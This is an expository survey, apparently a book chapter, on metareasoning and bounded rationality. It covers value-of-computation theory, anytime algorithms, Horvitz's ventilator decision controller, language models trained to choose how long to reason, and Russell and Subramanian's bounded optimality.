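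A blinkered agent handles the example with B at 0.4 correctly, because both computations are about B. It can still stop too soon when it needs to examine two actions. Suppose A is worth 0.68 or 0.52, B is worth 0.58 or 0.42, and each needs a separate computation. The choice changes only if A turns out to be worth 0.52 and B 0.58. Running both computations has an expected gain of 0.015, but the blinkered agent calculates no gain from examining either action alone. In tests with 25 gambles, the blinkered policy still did significantly better than the one-step rule and every other method tested.

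An agent can give each action a score for how much it deserves further study and always examine the one with the highest score. This works for certain bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Hay and colleagues showed that it does not always work for choosing computations, because the value of examining one action depends on the alternatives. In their example, one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, a second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known value. Examining either uncertain option lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the known option is worth 0, the agent should examine the first option first, because the second is better than the known option even if it is worth only 0.25. If the known option is worth 1, the agent should examine the second option first, because learning that it is worth only 0.25 would make the agent choose the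 known option instead.

Go programs of the time chose moves by Monte Carlo search, which plays out many partly random games from the current position and compares the results. A popular method, UCT, chose which moves to try in these simulated games with a rule designed for choosing among slot machines. A gambler loses money by playing a bad machine, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. A program that uses the gambler's rule is therefore too reluctant to examine moves that currently look poor. The rule also has no provision for stopping, because it was designed for a gambler who keeps playing.

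In a Go program, Hay and colleagues replaced UCT's rule for choosing which first move to simulate with one based on the value of information, and kept UCT for later moves in the search. They had no reliable prior probabilities for Go positions, so they estimated the value of further simulations with upper bounds that hold for any distribution. When the bound fell below a threshold, the program stopped and saved its unused simulations for later turns. On a 9 × 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the UCT version of the same program.

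The advantage was largest with a medium number of simulations, because stopping early led to bad moves when there were few and the saved simulations added little when there were many. The UCT version was strong, but the program included a more powerful engine. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from choosing better simulations and how much from saving some for later, though the margin was even larger when neither program could reuse simulations from earlier turns.

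### Deciding how to decide

Every method so far uses some computation to choose computations, and type II rationality seems to require that this computation be chosen well too. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the resulting regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. In the basic problem, D₀, the options are amounts of money. The saver also has to choose a way of deliberating about the amount, which gives a larger problem, D₁. She could then think about how to choose a way of deliberating, which gives D₂, and so on without end. Each problem improves on the one before it for the same reason, so it is hard to justify stopping at any of them.

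Some economists have tried to follow the hierarchy to its limit. They prove that after enough steps, possibly infinitely many, the problems converge on one that contains every option for acting and deliberating. They define rational choice as the best option in that problem. Thorstad objects that the higher problems look less and less like anything a limited agent faces. The effort needed to solve them rises quickly, and the benefit soon shrinks.

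The regress is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. The surest way to find out how useful a computation is is to run it, but by then the agent has already used the computing resources. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) reports that most recent studies have used greedy or approximate solutions or kept to small problems, and it develops methods that handle substantially larger ones.

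Programs such as MGSS2 escape the regress because they choose computations by a fixed rule, without reasoning about how to choose. The rule only needs to be quick to apply and to save more computation than it uses. Designers can do much of the work it requires once, in advance. Before MGSS2 played any games, Russell calculated tables of the distributions it needed. An optimal policy for a single uncertain gamble can also be computed in time that grows only as 1/*c*², and Hay and colleagues suggested doing this when each simulation takes a lot of computation or the decision is critical.

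This stops the regress inside the agent, but the designers still have to choose the rule. Russell and Subramanian noticed that an agent considering only its present decision can hardly justify running anything but the best sequence of computations. A rule that takes little computation but sometimes picks the wrong sequence makes sense only as part of a program that will face many decisions. This was one of their reasons for choosing among whole programs rather than among computations.

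A program can also learn its rule from practice. The one-step value of a computation underestimates its true value because it ignores the computations that might follow, while the value of perfect information overestimates it. Both are fairly easy to calculate, and a program can learn from many decisions what mixture of them best predicts the true value. Some psychologists think people similarly learn from experience which kinds of thinking are worth the effort. Learning takes a lot of computation, but all later decisions benefit from it. A rule learned on one kind of problem may stop too early or too late on another, as the house seller risked doing when she kept her aspiration level after the market changed.

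### Thorstad's separation of levels

Neither a fixed rule nor a learned one settles whether the resulting action is rational. Thorstad pairs the regress with a second paradox, which he calls the problem of rational irrationality. Someone booking a hotel for a conference decides to take the first room that costs under $150, is within five miles, has three stars and offers breakfast. This is a sensible way to choose, but it leads her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and take a barely satisfactory one near her price limit. If someone pointed this out, she would probably change her mind. The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921 and held that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation isn't worth the time and effort.

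The booking is rational by Simon's standard of procedural rationality because she used a rational method to make it. Most theorists of bounded rationality have followed Simon, and some extend his answer to the regress by making the rationality of lower levels depend on the rationality of the highest level.

Thorstad objects that this forces the same verdict on actions, deliberation and the control of deliberation, which can go wrong separately. He gives the example of a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs ten cents, although the right answer is five. Psychologists at first blamed this error on a failure to notice that the quick method might be wrong, but later experiments found that people do show signs of knowing they could be mistaken. So it is not obvious that people who make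 the error are failing to monitor their own thinking.

He proposes to assess each level separately. On this view, satisficing can be a rational way to choose a hotel even though booking the worse room can be an irrational act. These judgments are consistent because one is about the method and the other is about the act. The regress also becomes much less of a problem. How much to save is a question about D₀, and how to deliberate about it is a question about D₁, so we can answer either one without first answering a question at the top of an infinite hierarchy.

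The verdicts can differ for the agent that considers B at 0.4. It applies a one-step rule, stops at once and takes A. Given its estimates at the time, A is the right action. If the computations take little time, stopping was a mistake, because running one and perhaps both would have had a positive expected value. Yet using the one-step rule may still have been right, if a rule that looked two steps ahead would have lost more through extra computation over many decisions than it gained through better choices. The agent's designer has to give priority to the judgement about the rule, since the rule is what she can choose.

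## Computational rationality and the choice of when to stop

Russell and Wefald's game programs always had a move ready, because a search that stops early can still return the move that looks best so far. Many other algorithms produce no answer until they finish. If a medical program needs ten minutes to compute the probability of a disease and the doctor can wait only five, the doctor has to act without its answer. Horvitz worked on this problem at Stanford in the 1980s, in research on medical decision-making.

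### Partial answers and the cost of delay

Horvitz pointed out in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) that computer scientists mostly studied how long an algorithm takes to finish. This makes sense if an unfinished result is worthless, but unfinished results are often useful. If a program that sorts patients by urgency has found the ten most urgent cases, a doctor can start with those before the program ranks the rest.

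He wanted flexible algorithms, whose results improve steadily with time and eventually reach the exact answer. Such an algorithm usually takes longer to finish than one that gives an answer only at the end, because producing usable partial results is extra work, but it is still the better choice for a program that often has to stop early or does not know how long it has.

Horvitz separated the value of a result from the cost of waiting for it. The first is the expected utility of the best action the agent can choose with the result it has so far. The second includes anything lost through the computation itself, such as the harm to a patient who is waiting for treatment. In the simplest case, the net value of computing for a time *t* is

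V(*t*) = value of the result after *t* − cost of waiting for *t*

A controller, a separate part of the program, monitors the main computation and stops it when no amount of further computing would raise the net value. The expected change in net value is Russell and Wefald's value of computation. This stopping standard is more demanding than Simon's. Horvitz thought that simple satisficing methods might fall far short of a more careful analysis, and that the losses could be serious in high-stakes decisions.

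His main example is a program that advises on a patient in intensive care whose breathing is getting worse. The treatment is dangerous, so the advice depends on the probability that the patient has a certain condition. The program can use any of three methods. One calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability and gradually narrows them. Another estimates the probability by random simulation, and its estimate improves faster at first but more slowly later. The third looks up a stored rule, which takes almost no time, but its answer never improves.

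Bounding has the highest net value if the patient can wait. Simulation is better if oxygen levels become critically low, and the program should use the stored rule if blood pressure suddenly collapses. Horvitz drew the curves behind this example by hand as an illustration. Two years later, he and two colleagues measured how fast one such method improves.

### The ventilator decision

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and a program has to recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is put on one unnecessarily, it may take a long time to wean her off it, and she risks dying of pneumonia or another disease while she waits. She may have a cardiac arrest if she needs a ventilator and does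 not get one.

Suppose, for illustration, that putting a patient on a ventilator needlessly lowers utility by 0.2 and that leaving respiratory failure untreated lowers it by 0.6. The ventilator is then the better choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. A program that has narrowed the probability to between 0.3 and 0.8 can stop, because every value in that range favors the ventilator. If the bounds are 0.1 and 0.6, further computing might change the recommendation.

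To calculate the value of further computing, the controller needs an estimate of how fast the bounds will narrow. Horvitz and his colleagues measured this on a 37-node belief network, a diagram of which medical conditions and symptoms depend on which others, with probabilities attached. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks can take time that grows exponentially with their size, so the program used an approximate method from *Bounded Conditioning*, by Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper. The method splits the problem into simpler cases, each assuming particular values for a few of the nodes, and solves the most probable cases first. The unsolved cases limit how far the final probability can move, which gives the bounds.

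One way of splitting the network produced 144 subproblems. Each took about 12 seconds on a computer of the time, so solving them all would have taken nearly half an hour. But in a typical calculation, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds.

With this rate, the controller can compare different amounts of further computing. Suppose the bounds are 0.1 and 0.6, and each minute of delay lowers utility by 0.005. If the program has no other information, Horvitz and colleagues proposed treating every value between the bounds as equally likely. The program would therefore act on the midpoint, 0.35, and recommend the ventilator. If the future, narrower bounds are equally likely to fall anywhere within the present ones, the calculation gives these results:

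| Further computing | Gap between the bounds | Expected gain | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.003 | −0.002 |
| 72 seconds | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 108 seconds | 0.063 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 144 seconds | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

A controller that looked only 36 seconds ahead would stop immediately, the same mistake a one-step rule makes in Russell and Wefald's theory. Horvitz and his colleagues avoided this mistake by having the program stop only when no amount of further computing time has a positive net value. Here the program should plan to compute for about 108 seconds, and it can recalculate as the bounds narrow.

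Their own model of delay was more realistic than one with a fixed loss per minute. Waiting harms the patient only if she is in respiratory failure, and the longer she waits, the less good the ventilator will do. The threshold for recommending the ventilator therefore rises with time.

In the cases they tried, the program could often settle the decision well before it had computed the final probability, and it gained much of the value of a complete calculation early. They called this work preliminary. They tested how the network responded to single pieces of evidence and measured the algorithm's progress rather than patient outcomes. They also warned that calculating the value of computation can itself take significant time, and suggested working out some control rules in advance.

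### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, called flexible methods "anytime algorithms", the name most computer scientists now use. An anytime algorithm returns some answer whenever it is interrupted, and its answers improve in a well-behaved way as it runs. A performance profile is a curve showing how good the answer is likely to be after any given amount of time. The measured narrowing of the bounds in the ventilator study is an example.

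Dean and Boddy imagined a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to identify each one after it comes into view and before it reaches the end. An algorithm that always takes five seconds is useless when the robot has four, and does no better when the robot has ten. An anytime algorithm can use whatever time is available.

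A performance profile and a cost of time together determine when to stop. Suppose that the quality of an answer after *t* units of time is 1 − e^(−*t*), so that it rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. If each unit of time costs 0.1, the net value is

V(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*) − 0.1*t*

Quality increases at a rate of e^(−*t*), so thinking is worthwhile until this rate falls to 0.1. That happens when *t* = ln 10, or about 2.3.

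| Time spent | Quality | Cost of time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 2.3 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

An agent that insists on a nearly perfect answer ends up with nothing, while one that stops a little early or late loses very little. If the penalty per unit of time doubles, the best stopping time falls to 1.6 units and the quality to 0.8. If the penalty is 1 or more, the agent should act without thinking.

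In his 1987 example, Horvitz multiplied the value of the result by a factor that shrinks with time, instead of subtracting a cost. If the factor is e^(−0.1*t*), the best stopping time is ln 11, or about 2.4, so it hardly matters here whether we multiply by the factor or subtract a cost.

The robot may also have to divide its time among several objects. Dean and Boddy showed that if every profile has diminishing returns, the robot should always work on the decision that is currently improving fastest. Suppose two objects will reach the end of the belt in three units of time, both have the profile above, and identifying the first is worth twice as much as identifying the second. The best plan is to spend about 1.85 units on the first and 1.15 on the second, for a total value of 2.37. Equal shares would give 2.33, and spending all the time on the first object would give 1.90. This method assumes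 the decisions are independent and that working out the schedule takes negligible time.

In many systems, decisions about when to stop are not independent. If a robot has to identify an object and then plan how to pick it up, a mistake at the first stage can ruin the second, so the best amount of time for one stage depends on the other. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveyed the control problems that arise when designers combine several anytime algorithms in one system.

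A profile is an average over many problems, so a particular run may go better or worse than average. A controller can check on progress, but checking takes time. *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (1996) presents a method that accounts for how much the algorithm's performance varies, how well the monitor can judge the current answer, and how much overhead monitoring adds.

Monitoring sometimes gains very little. Suppose half of all problems have the profile above, and the other half take four times as long to reach any given quality. The best stopping time is 2.3 for the easy problems and 3.7 for the hard ones. An agent that cannot tell them apart does best by always stopping at about 2.65, which gives an average net value of 0.442. Knowing each problem's type from the start would raise the average only to 0.452. A monitor that takes more than a tenth of a unit of time is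 not worth running, even though it would change the stopping time on hard problems by more than a whole unit.

### From controllers to brains

The controller in the ventilator program is an early example of what Horvitz and others call computational rationality. In *Computational rationality*, Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) later used the term more broadly, for the aim of finding the decisions with the highest expected utility while accounting for the time and other resources that computation uses, in problems where an agent can only approximate most of the calculations. They proposed it as a common framework for AI, psychology and neuroscience. Under this definition, some apparent errors in human judgment may result from using limited mental resources well.

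They also allowed the benefits and drawbacks of thinking to be weighed before the agent starts. Engineers can work out a policy for when to think, or one can evolve. An animal may also learn when to think. It can act on stored estimates of how well each action has worked before, or it can plan by imagining the consequences of each action, which takes longer but adapts better to change. Gershman and his colleagues suggested that the stored estimates might include one for planning. The animal would then treat planning as another action and do it when it seemed likely to be worthwhile, without a separate calculation each time.

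This fits some of what is known about habits. Early in training, an animal's stored estimates are poor, so planning is worth the effort. With practice, the estimates become good enough to rely on, but relying on them makes the animal's behavior less flexible. A heavily trained animal will keep working for a food that experimenters have since paired with illness.

Gershman and colleagues admitted that a truly unified theory was still mostly unrealised. The wider definition is also harder to test. In the ventilator study, doctors could state how harmful delay would be, and researchers could measure how fast the bounds narrowed. Researchers studying a brain usually have to infer both from the behaviour they are trying to explain.

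### Language models that choose how long to reason

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each token (a word or part of a word) takes time and computing power to produce. Like the ventilator program, these models therefore have to choose when to stop reasoning and answer.

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to make this choice with a reward based on Russell and Wefald's theory. They treated the chain of reasoning as the computation and the answer as the action. For a question *x*, a chain of reasoning *z* and a correct answer *y*, the reward is

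R = log P(*y* | *x*, *z*) − log P(*y* | *x*) − γ × (number of tokens in *z*)

The first two terms measure how much reasoning raises the model's probability of the correct answer, and γ sets the penalty per token. If reasoning raises that probability from 0.25 to 0.9, the gain is 1.28. If reasoning raises it only from 0.9 to 0.95, the gain is 0.05, and even a short chain may not be worthwhile.

The researchers used two versions of Meta's Llama model, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and 4,096 training questions on science, common sense, mathematics and logic. In each of five rounds, the model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained it on the chains whose reward was above the average for that question. They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on any chain that leads to the right answer, and with models that they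 prompted with worked examples but did not train further.

| Method | Accuracy, smaller model | Tokens | Accuracy, larger model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 34.8% | 262 | 56.4% | 254 |
| STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 61.9% | 215 |
| Value-of-computation reward | 50.1% | 171 | 63.5% | 146 |

With the new reward, the smaller model used 23% fewer tokens than with STaR, and the larger model used 32% fewer. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance.

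It is less clear that the models learned to match the amount of reasoning to the difficulty of the question. De Sabbata and colleagues counted a question as easy if the model could answer it correctly without reasoning. With the new reward, the smaller model used 50% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% fewer with STaR. The larger model used 36% fewer with either method. The new reward made the larger model reason less in general, but no more selectively than STaR did.

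On a test of 10,000 multiple-choice questions unlike those in training, the larger model used 28% fewer tokens than with STaR, but its accuracy fell from 40.2% to 36.4%. The margins of error overlap, and the researchers described performance as similar. Still, a real drop would not be surprising, because the stopping rule was learned on different questions. The smaller model used 36% fewer tokens than with STaR and was slightly more accurate.

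The reward is also closer to an ordinary length penalty than it looks. Its second term, the probability of the correct answer without any reasoning, is the same for all four chains that a model writes for a question. The term therefore cancels out when the researchers compare each chain with the average, and it doesn't affect which chains they keep. The rest of the reward is a score for how probable the chain makes the correct answer, minus a penalty for length.

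In 2025, Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette rewarded models for correct answers to mathematical problems and applied a plain penalty for long reasoning, which also shortened the reasoning. The main difference is that they scored an answer as right or wrong, while De Sabbata and colleagues gave a chain of reasoning partial credit for making the right answer more probable. Partial credit also works when there is no simple way to check an answer.

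Both kinds of training need the correct answers, which a model does not have when someone uses it, so it can then only follow the habits it learned. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) notes that De Sabbata and colleagues' method improves how a model uses its existing reasoning abilities but adds no new component for monitoring them. The method belongs with the policies that Gershman and his colleagues described as worked out in advance, whereas the ventilator program had a controller that kept calculating while the patient waited.

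Later work has restored explicit control. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that decides, as a separate step, what work is worth doing next. In tests with three leading models on four benchmarks, it beat the same models without this step in every comparison at the main budget settings. It used more of its computation budget than the other agents did, and it kept improving with larger budgets when they often levelled off. This is consistent with Horvitz's theory. If an agent has a fixed budget and no penalty for using it, it should stop only when the budget runs out, as long as more work still improves the answer.

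*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports two other recent results on when to stop or move on to another question. Hammar and colleagues analysed a model that repeatedly revises its own answer, and found that it should stop at a threshold that does not depend on how many rounds remain. Simon's house seller has this kind of threshold, because her level stays at 0.8 however many offers she has refused. Fan and colleagues gave reasoning models a single token budget for several questions, and found that the models responded only weakly to how many points each question was worth. By Dean and Boddy's rule, a question worth twice as many points should get more of the budget, as the more valuable object on the conveyor belt does.

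People and models also differ in when they stop working on a problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) analyses this difference using a one-step value of computation. Someone who quickly abandons a hard problem may have judged, perhaps correctly, that more work was unlikely to help. A model may continue because it estimates a larger improvement from further work than the person does, or because it estimates the same improvement but gives it more weight.

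The paper proposes an experiment to measure how much further reasoning helps a model. It would assign reasoning budgets at random and record how often the model answers each question correctly at each budget. Random assignment is needed because models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so in ordinary use long reasoning can be correlated with wrong answers even when it helps. The results would give a performance profile for each question. They would also show whether the model's reasoning is an anytime algorithm in Dean and Boddy's sense, which it may not be, since further reasoning can lead the model to abandon a correct answer.

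## Bounded optimality and the best program for a given machine

A controller that decides when to stop computing takes up time on the same machine as the computation it controls. Russell, Wefald and Horvitz tried to keep this overhead small, but designers could not use their theories to determine how much control is worth having. Russell and Subramanian addressed this question by comparing whole programs, including their controllers, by how well each performs on a particular machine.

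### Agent functions and the programs that produce them

Their definition starts from behaviour alone. An agent function *f* specifies what an agent does at each moment, given everything it has perceived so far. Doing nothing while thinking counts as an action, so the function covers how long the agent takes as well as what it chooses. Two chess players who always make the same moves have different agent functions if one is slower.

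An agent consists of a machine *M* and a program *l*. At each time step, the machine executes a limited number of the program's instructions. It reads the latest percept, updates its memory and outputs an action, often the null action. A program running on a machine therefore produces exactly one agent function. Russell and Subramanian write Feasible(*M*) for the set of agent functions that programs can produce on *M*. Perfect chess under tournament rules is not in this set for any real computer.

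The utility function *U* assigns a number to the whole history of the environment, and it belongs to the designer. The program need not represent it in any way, just as a thermostat contains no description of comfort. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will face gives each environment *E* in a set **E** a probability *p*(*E*). The value of a program is its average utility over the set:

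V(*l*, *M*, **E**) = Σ *p*(*E*) × V(*l*, *M*, *E*)

The bounded-optimal program has the highest value of all the programs that *M* can run:

*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax V(*l*, *M*, **E**), taken over all *l* that *M* can run

Perfect rationality uses the same formula but maximises over every agent function, whether or not any program produces it on *M*.

Some program always satisfies the definition, since a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. Eight megabytes can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of these play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score against a given population of opponents. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) recalled that he had been looking for a definition of intelligence that was bound to have a solution, because perfect rationality was unattainable even in chess.

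The definition also stops the regress of deciding how to decide. If a chess program spends a tenth of a second choosing which lines to examine, it has a tenth of a second less to examine them, and V already reflects the effect on its results. The same is true of any time it spends choosing how to choose. V is therefore the same measure for a program with three layers of control as for a program with none. The agent never has to justify its top layer, because the comparison between programs takes place outside the agent.

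Someone still has to make that comparison. The economist Reinhard Selten insisted that bounded rationality "should not be confused with optimization under cognitive constraints", and *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) gives his reason, which is the same regress. The regress arises for anyone who has an unfamiliar problem and no ready-made rule for solving it. That includes a designer looking for the best program, and the designer's problem is much larger than any the agent will face.

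Choosing among programs can change what counts as rational behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Perfectly rational players who repeat the game a known number of times betray each other in every round. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Limited memory can make cooperation possible, according to a theorem that Abraham Neyman stated in 1985 and others later proved. If each player is a simple program whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, the game has an equilibrium in which they essentially cooperate. For example, a program with fewer states than there are rounds cannot count as far as the last round, so it cannot plan to betray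 its partner there. Russell and Subramanian regarded this as a result about bounded optimality with a limit on memory instead of speed.

### Three rules and an uncertain deadline

Russell and Subramanian proved their results for agents built from ready-made decision rules. Each rule takes a known time to run and then recommends an action. The rule's quality is the expected utility of that action. A program is a list of rules to run in order. When the deadline arrives, the agent takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule it has completed, then starts afresh on a new problem.

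In their example, a quick rule has a quality of 0.2 and takes two seconds, a medium rule has a quality of 0.5 and takes five, and a slow rule has a quality of 0.7 and takes seven. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds, and an agent that has completed no rule by then gets nothing. Suppose the program runs the quick rule and then the medium one, which finishes after seven seconds. The deadline has a 50% chance of falling between the two finishing times and a 30% chance of falling later, so the program's value is

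V = (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.25

| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 | 0.21 |
| Quick, medium | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| Quick, slow | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| Medium, slow | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
| Quick, medium, slow | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

The slow rule gives the best answers, but on its own it has only a 30% chance of finishing in time. The medium rule does better. Running the quick rule first makes no difference here because each rule's quality is a tenth of its running time, so the quick rule gains 0.06 when the deadline comes early and loses 0.06 by delaying the medium rule. If the quick rule's quality were 0.3, running it first would raise the value to 0.30, while no single rule could do better than 0.25. Quick rules are worth running first when thinking has diminishing returns, as it does in most performance profiles.

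Russell and Subramanian proved that a single rule is enough when the deadline is known. The agent should run the best rule that will finish in time, which is the medium rule if it has six seconds and the slow one if it has eight. A single rule is also enough when there is no deadline but each second reduces the result's value by *c*. The agent should then run the rule with the highest quality after subtracting *c* times its running time. If *c* is 0.05, the slow rule is worth 0.35 and the medium rule 0.25.

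Uncertain deadlines are harder, because a sequence of rules may do better than any single rule. The theorems cover deadlines that come with a signal, which lets the agent act just in time, but not unannounced deadlines, such as the one facing a researcher who keeps improving a paper while a rival may be about to publish.

There is always an optimal program that runs its rules in order of increasing quality. With 40 rules, this still leaves about a trillion possible programs, but a designer can find the best one by dynamic programming, which builds up the answer from smaller problems. She fills in a table with the value of the best program that ends with a given rule at a given time, computing each entry from earlier ones. The work is proportional to *n*²*L*, where *n* is the number of rules and *L* is their total running time. For 40 rules that take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, that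 is about 1.3 million steps. If the deadline follows a uniform or exponential distribution, faster methods take on the order of *n*² or *n*³ steps.

John Binder found in 1994 that if an algorithm can learn about the deadline only by looking up its probability at one time after another, it needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case to reach the exact optimum. The table does not avoid this problem, because *L* can be enormous when running times are long or specified very precisely. Rounding the times gives a good approximation with much less work.

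### A simulated mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tried the method on a simulated machine that reads handwritten addresses and sends each letter to a bin. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to act on its best reading of the current one so far or reject it. The rules are neural networks. They assumed that a network running for *t* seconds reads an address correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9*t*), which is 59% for a one-second network and 99% for a five-second network. The designer could choose from 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds.

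They compared the optimal sequence of networks with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, which choose the network that has a 50% or a 90% chance of finishing before the next letter arrives. The optimal sequence and the best single network both achieved the most utility per second at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence did about 7% better than the single network with no extra computing power.

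The rules of thumb worked only under some conditions. The 50% network matched the best single network when the average gap between letters was two seconds or less, but did far worse when it was more than five seconds. The 90% network did poorly at average gaps of two seconds or less, and caught up once the average gap was more than four seconds.

In another test, letters arrived every 20 seconds on average, and Russell and Subramanian varied how irregular the arrivals were. As the irregularity grew, the optimal sequence's performance hardly changed, but its advantage over the best single network increased. A program with several rules of increasing sophistication nearly always has some answer ready. The comparison with a single network was natural because a real mail sorter of the time used one network on a chip. However, the size of the gain depends on an accuracy curve that the researchers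 chose for convenience.

A designer will rarely know the quality of each rule in advance. Suppose a learning algorithm uses sample problems to train one rule for each possible running time and to estimate each rule's quality. Its rules fall short of the best possible ones by at most ε, and its estimates are wrong by at most η. Russell and Subramanian proved that the program *l* built from these rules is nearly as good as the bounded-optimal one:

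V(*l*ₒₚₜ, *M*, **E**) − V(*l*, *M*, **E**) ≤ ε + 2η

Errors in the estimates count twice because the designer may overrate the program she picks and underrate a better one. If ε is 0.02 and η is 0.01, she loses at most 0.04.

The bound holds with probability greater than 1 − *m*(δ + δ′), where *m* is the number of rules in the optimal program, δ is the chance that a learned rule misses its target, and δ′ is the chance that an estimate misses its target. With three rules and δ and δ′ both 0.001, the probability is 0.994. This figure is slightly too high, because the proof needs accurate estimates for every rule the designer might have picked. With 40 candidate rules, it should be 0.957. For some classes of rule, the number of sample problems required grows only polynomially as the designer demands more accuracy. The theorem assumes that the designer already knows the running times and the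 distribution of deadlines.

### Programs that need only a faster machine

Exact optimality is fragile, because a slightly faster machine may have a different best program. Computer scientists avoid a similar difficulty by ignoring constant factors when they compare algorithms. By this standard, a sorting method whose running time grows as *n* log *n* is an advance on one that grows as *n*², but a trick that makes every multiplication a little faster is not.

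Russell and Subramanian applied this idea to agents. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is a constant *k* such that *l*, running on a machine *k* times faster, does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine:

V(*l*, *kM*, **E**) ≥ V(*l*′, *M*, **E**) for every program *l*′

This is the average-case version. The worst-case version compares the programs' lowest values in environments of a given complexity, and requires the inequality to hold only when the complexity is large enough. Both versions speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time, because the environment does not pause while the program runs and the program determines its own running time.

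For an ordinary computing problem, where only a correct solution has value and a faster one is worth more, the worst-case definition is equivalent to the usual definition of an optimal algorithm. For agents in general, the definition is of little help to a designer unless *k* is modest, because even Shannon's complete search of the chess tree finishes in time on a fast enough machine.

Under this looser standard, one program can handle many kinds of time pressure. Russell and Subramanian's universal program runs a series of programs, each the best for a fixed deadline, and the deadline doubles each time. In the example with three rules, the deadlines would be one, two, four and eight seconds. No rule can finish in one second. The quick rule is best for two or four seconds, and the slow rule is best for eight. The universal program therefore runs the quick rule twice and then the slow one.

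This program does poorly on the original machine, where its value is only 0.16 because the slow rule would finish after 11 seconds, too late to be useful. On a machine four times faster, the quick rule first finishes after 0.5 seconds and the slow rule after 2.75, and the value rises to 0.55, more than twice what the best program achieves on the original machine. Most of the improvement comes from the hardware, since a designer who knew the distribution of deadlines could get 0.58 from the faster machine. But the universal program gets within about 4% of that without using the distribution.

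A machine four times faster is always enough if each program in the series is the best for its deadline. If the actual deadline is *t* seconds, the first deadline in the doubling series 1, 2, 4, … that is at least *t* is less than 2*t*. The deadlines up to that point add up to less than twice the last one, so the original machine would finish all their programs in less than 4*t* seconds, and the faster machine finishes them in less than *t*. The universal program therefore has an answer by the actual deadline that is at least as good as that of a program designed for exactly *t* seconds. If the programs in the series are only asymptotically optimal, *k* is four times the largest constant that any of them needs.

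The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, the program stops then. If there is no deadline but delay carries a penalty, it needs an aspiration level, as Simon's house seller does. Russell and Subramanian set this level at the quality that the best program for that penalty reaches before it acts, so someone must already know what that quality is.

In the mail-sorting simulation, the universal program on a machine four times faster had higher throughput and accuracy at every arrival rate than the optimal sequence on the original machine. Designers can also combine several such programs into a larger system. Zilberstein and Russell showed in 1993 that if the parts are connected in a tree, the work of dividing a known total running time among them grows only in proportion to the system's size.

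### How far the results reach

The optimal mail sorter is the best fixed sequence of the available networks, which is not the same as the best program its machine could run. A better program might stop early when an address is clear and spend longer on messy handwriting. The theorems do not cover such programs, because they treat each rule as a black box whose quality depends on its running time and not on the letter. They also assume that each problem is independent of the one before, which is not true in chess, where a player's moves affect which positions she faces next.

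A designer who is wrong about the distribution of deadlines may choose the wrong program. If the deadline in the example could fall at any time in 20 seconds instead of ten, the slow rule would be worth 0.455 and the medium rule 0.375. A designer who expected ten seconds and chose the medium rule would lose about 18% of what she could have had. (BRIAs, which learn from experience which strategies to trust, do not need such a distribution.)

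For richer kinds of program, Russell and Subramanian had no general method for finding the best one. They expected optimal designs to be rather arcane and thought learning would play a large part in discovering them. But in their theorem on learning, the learner is separate from the agent. They suspected that an agent that learns as it goes and is too small to hold everything it will need may never settle on one best program and will have to keep rewriting itself.

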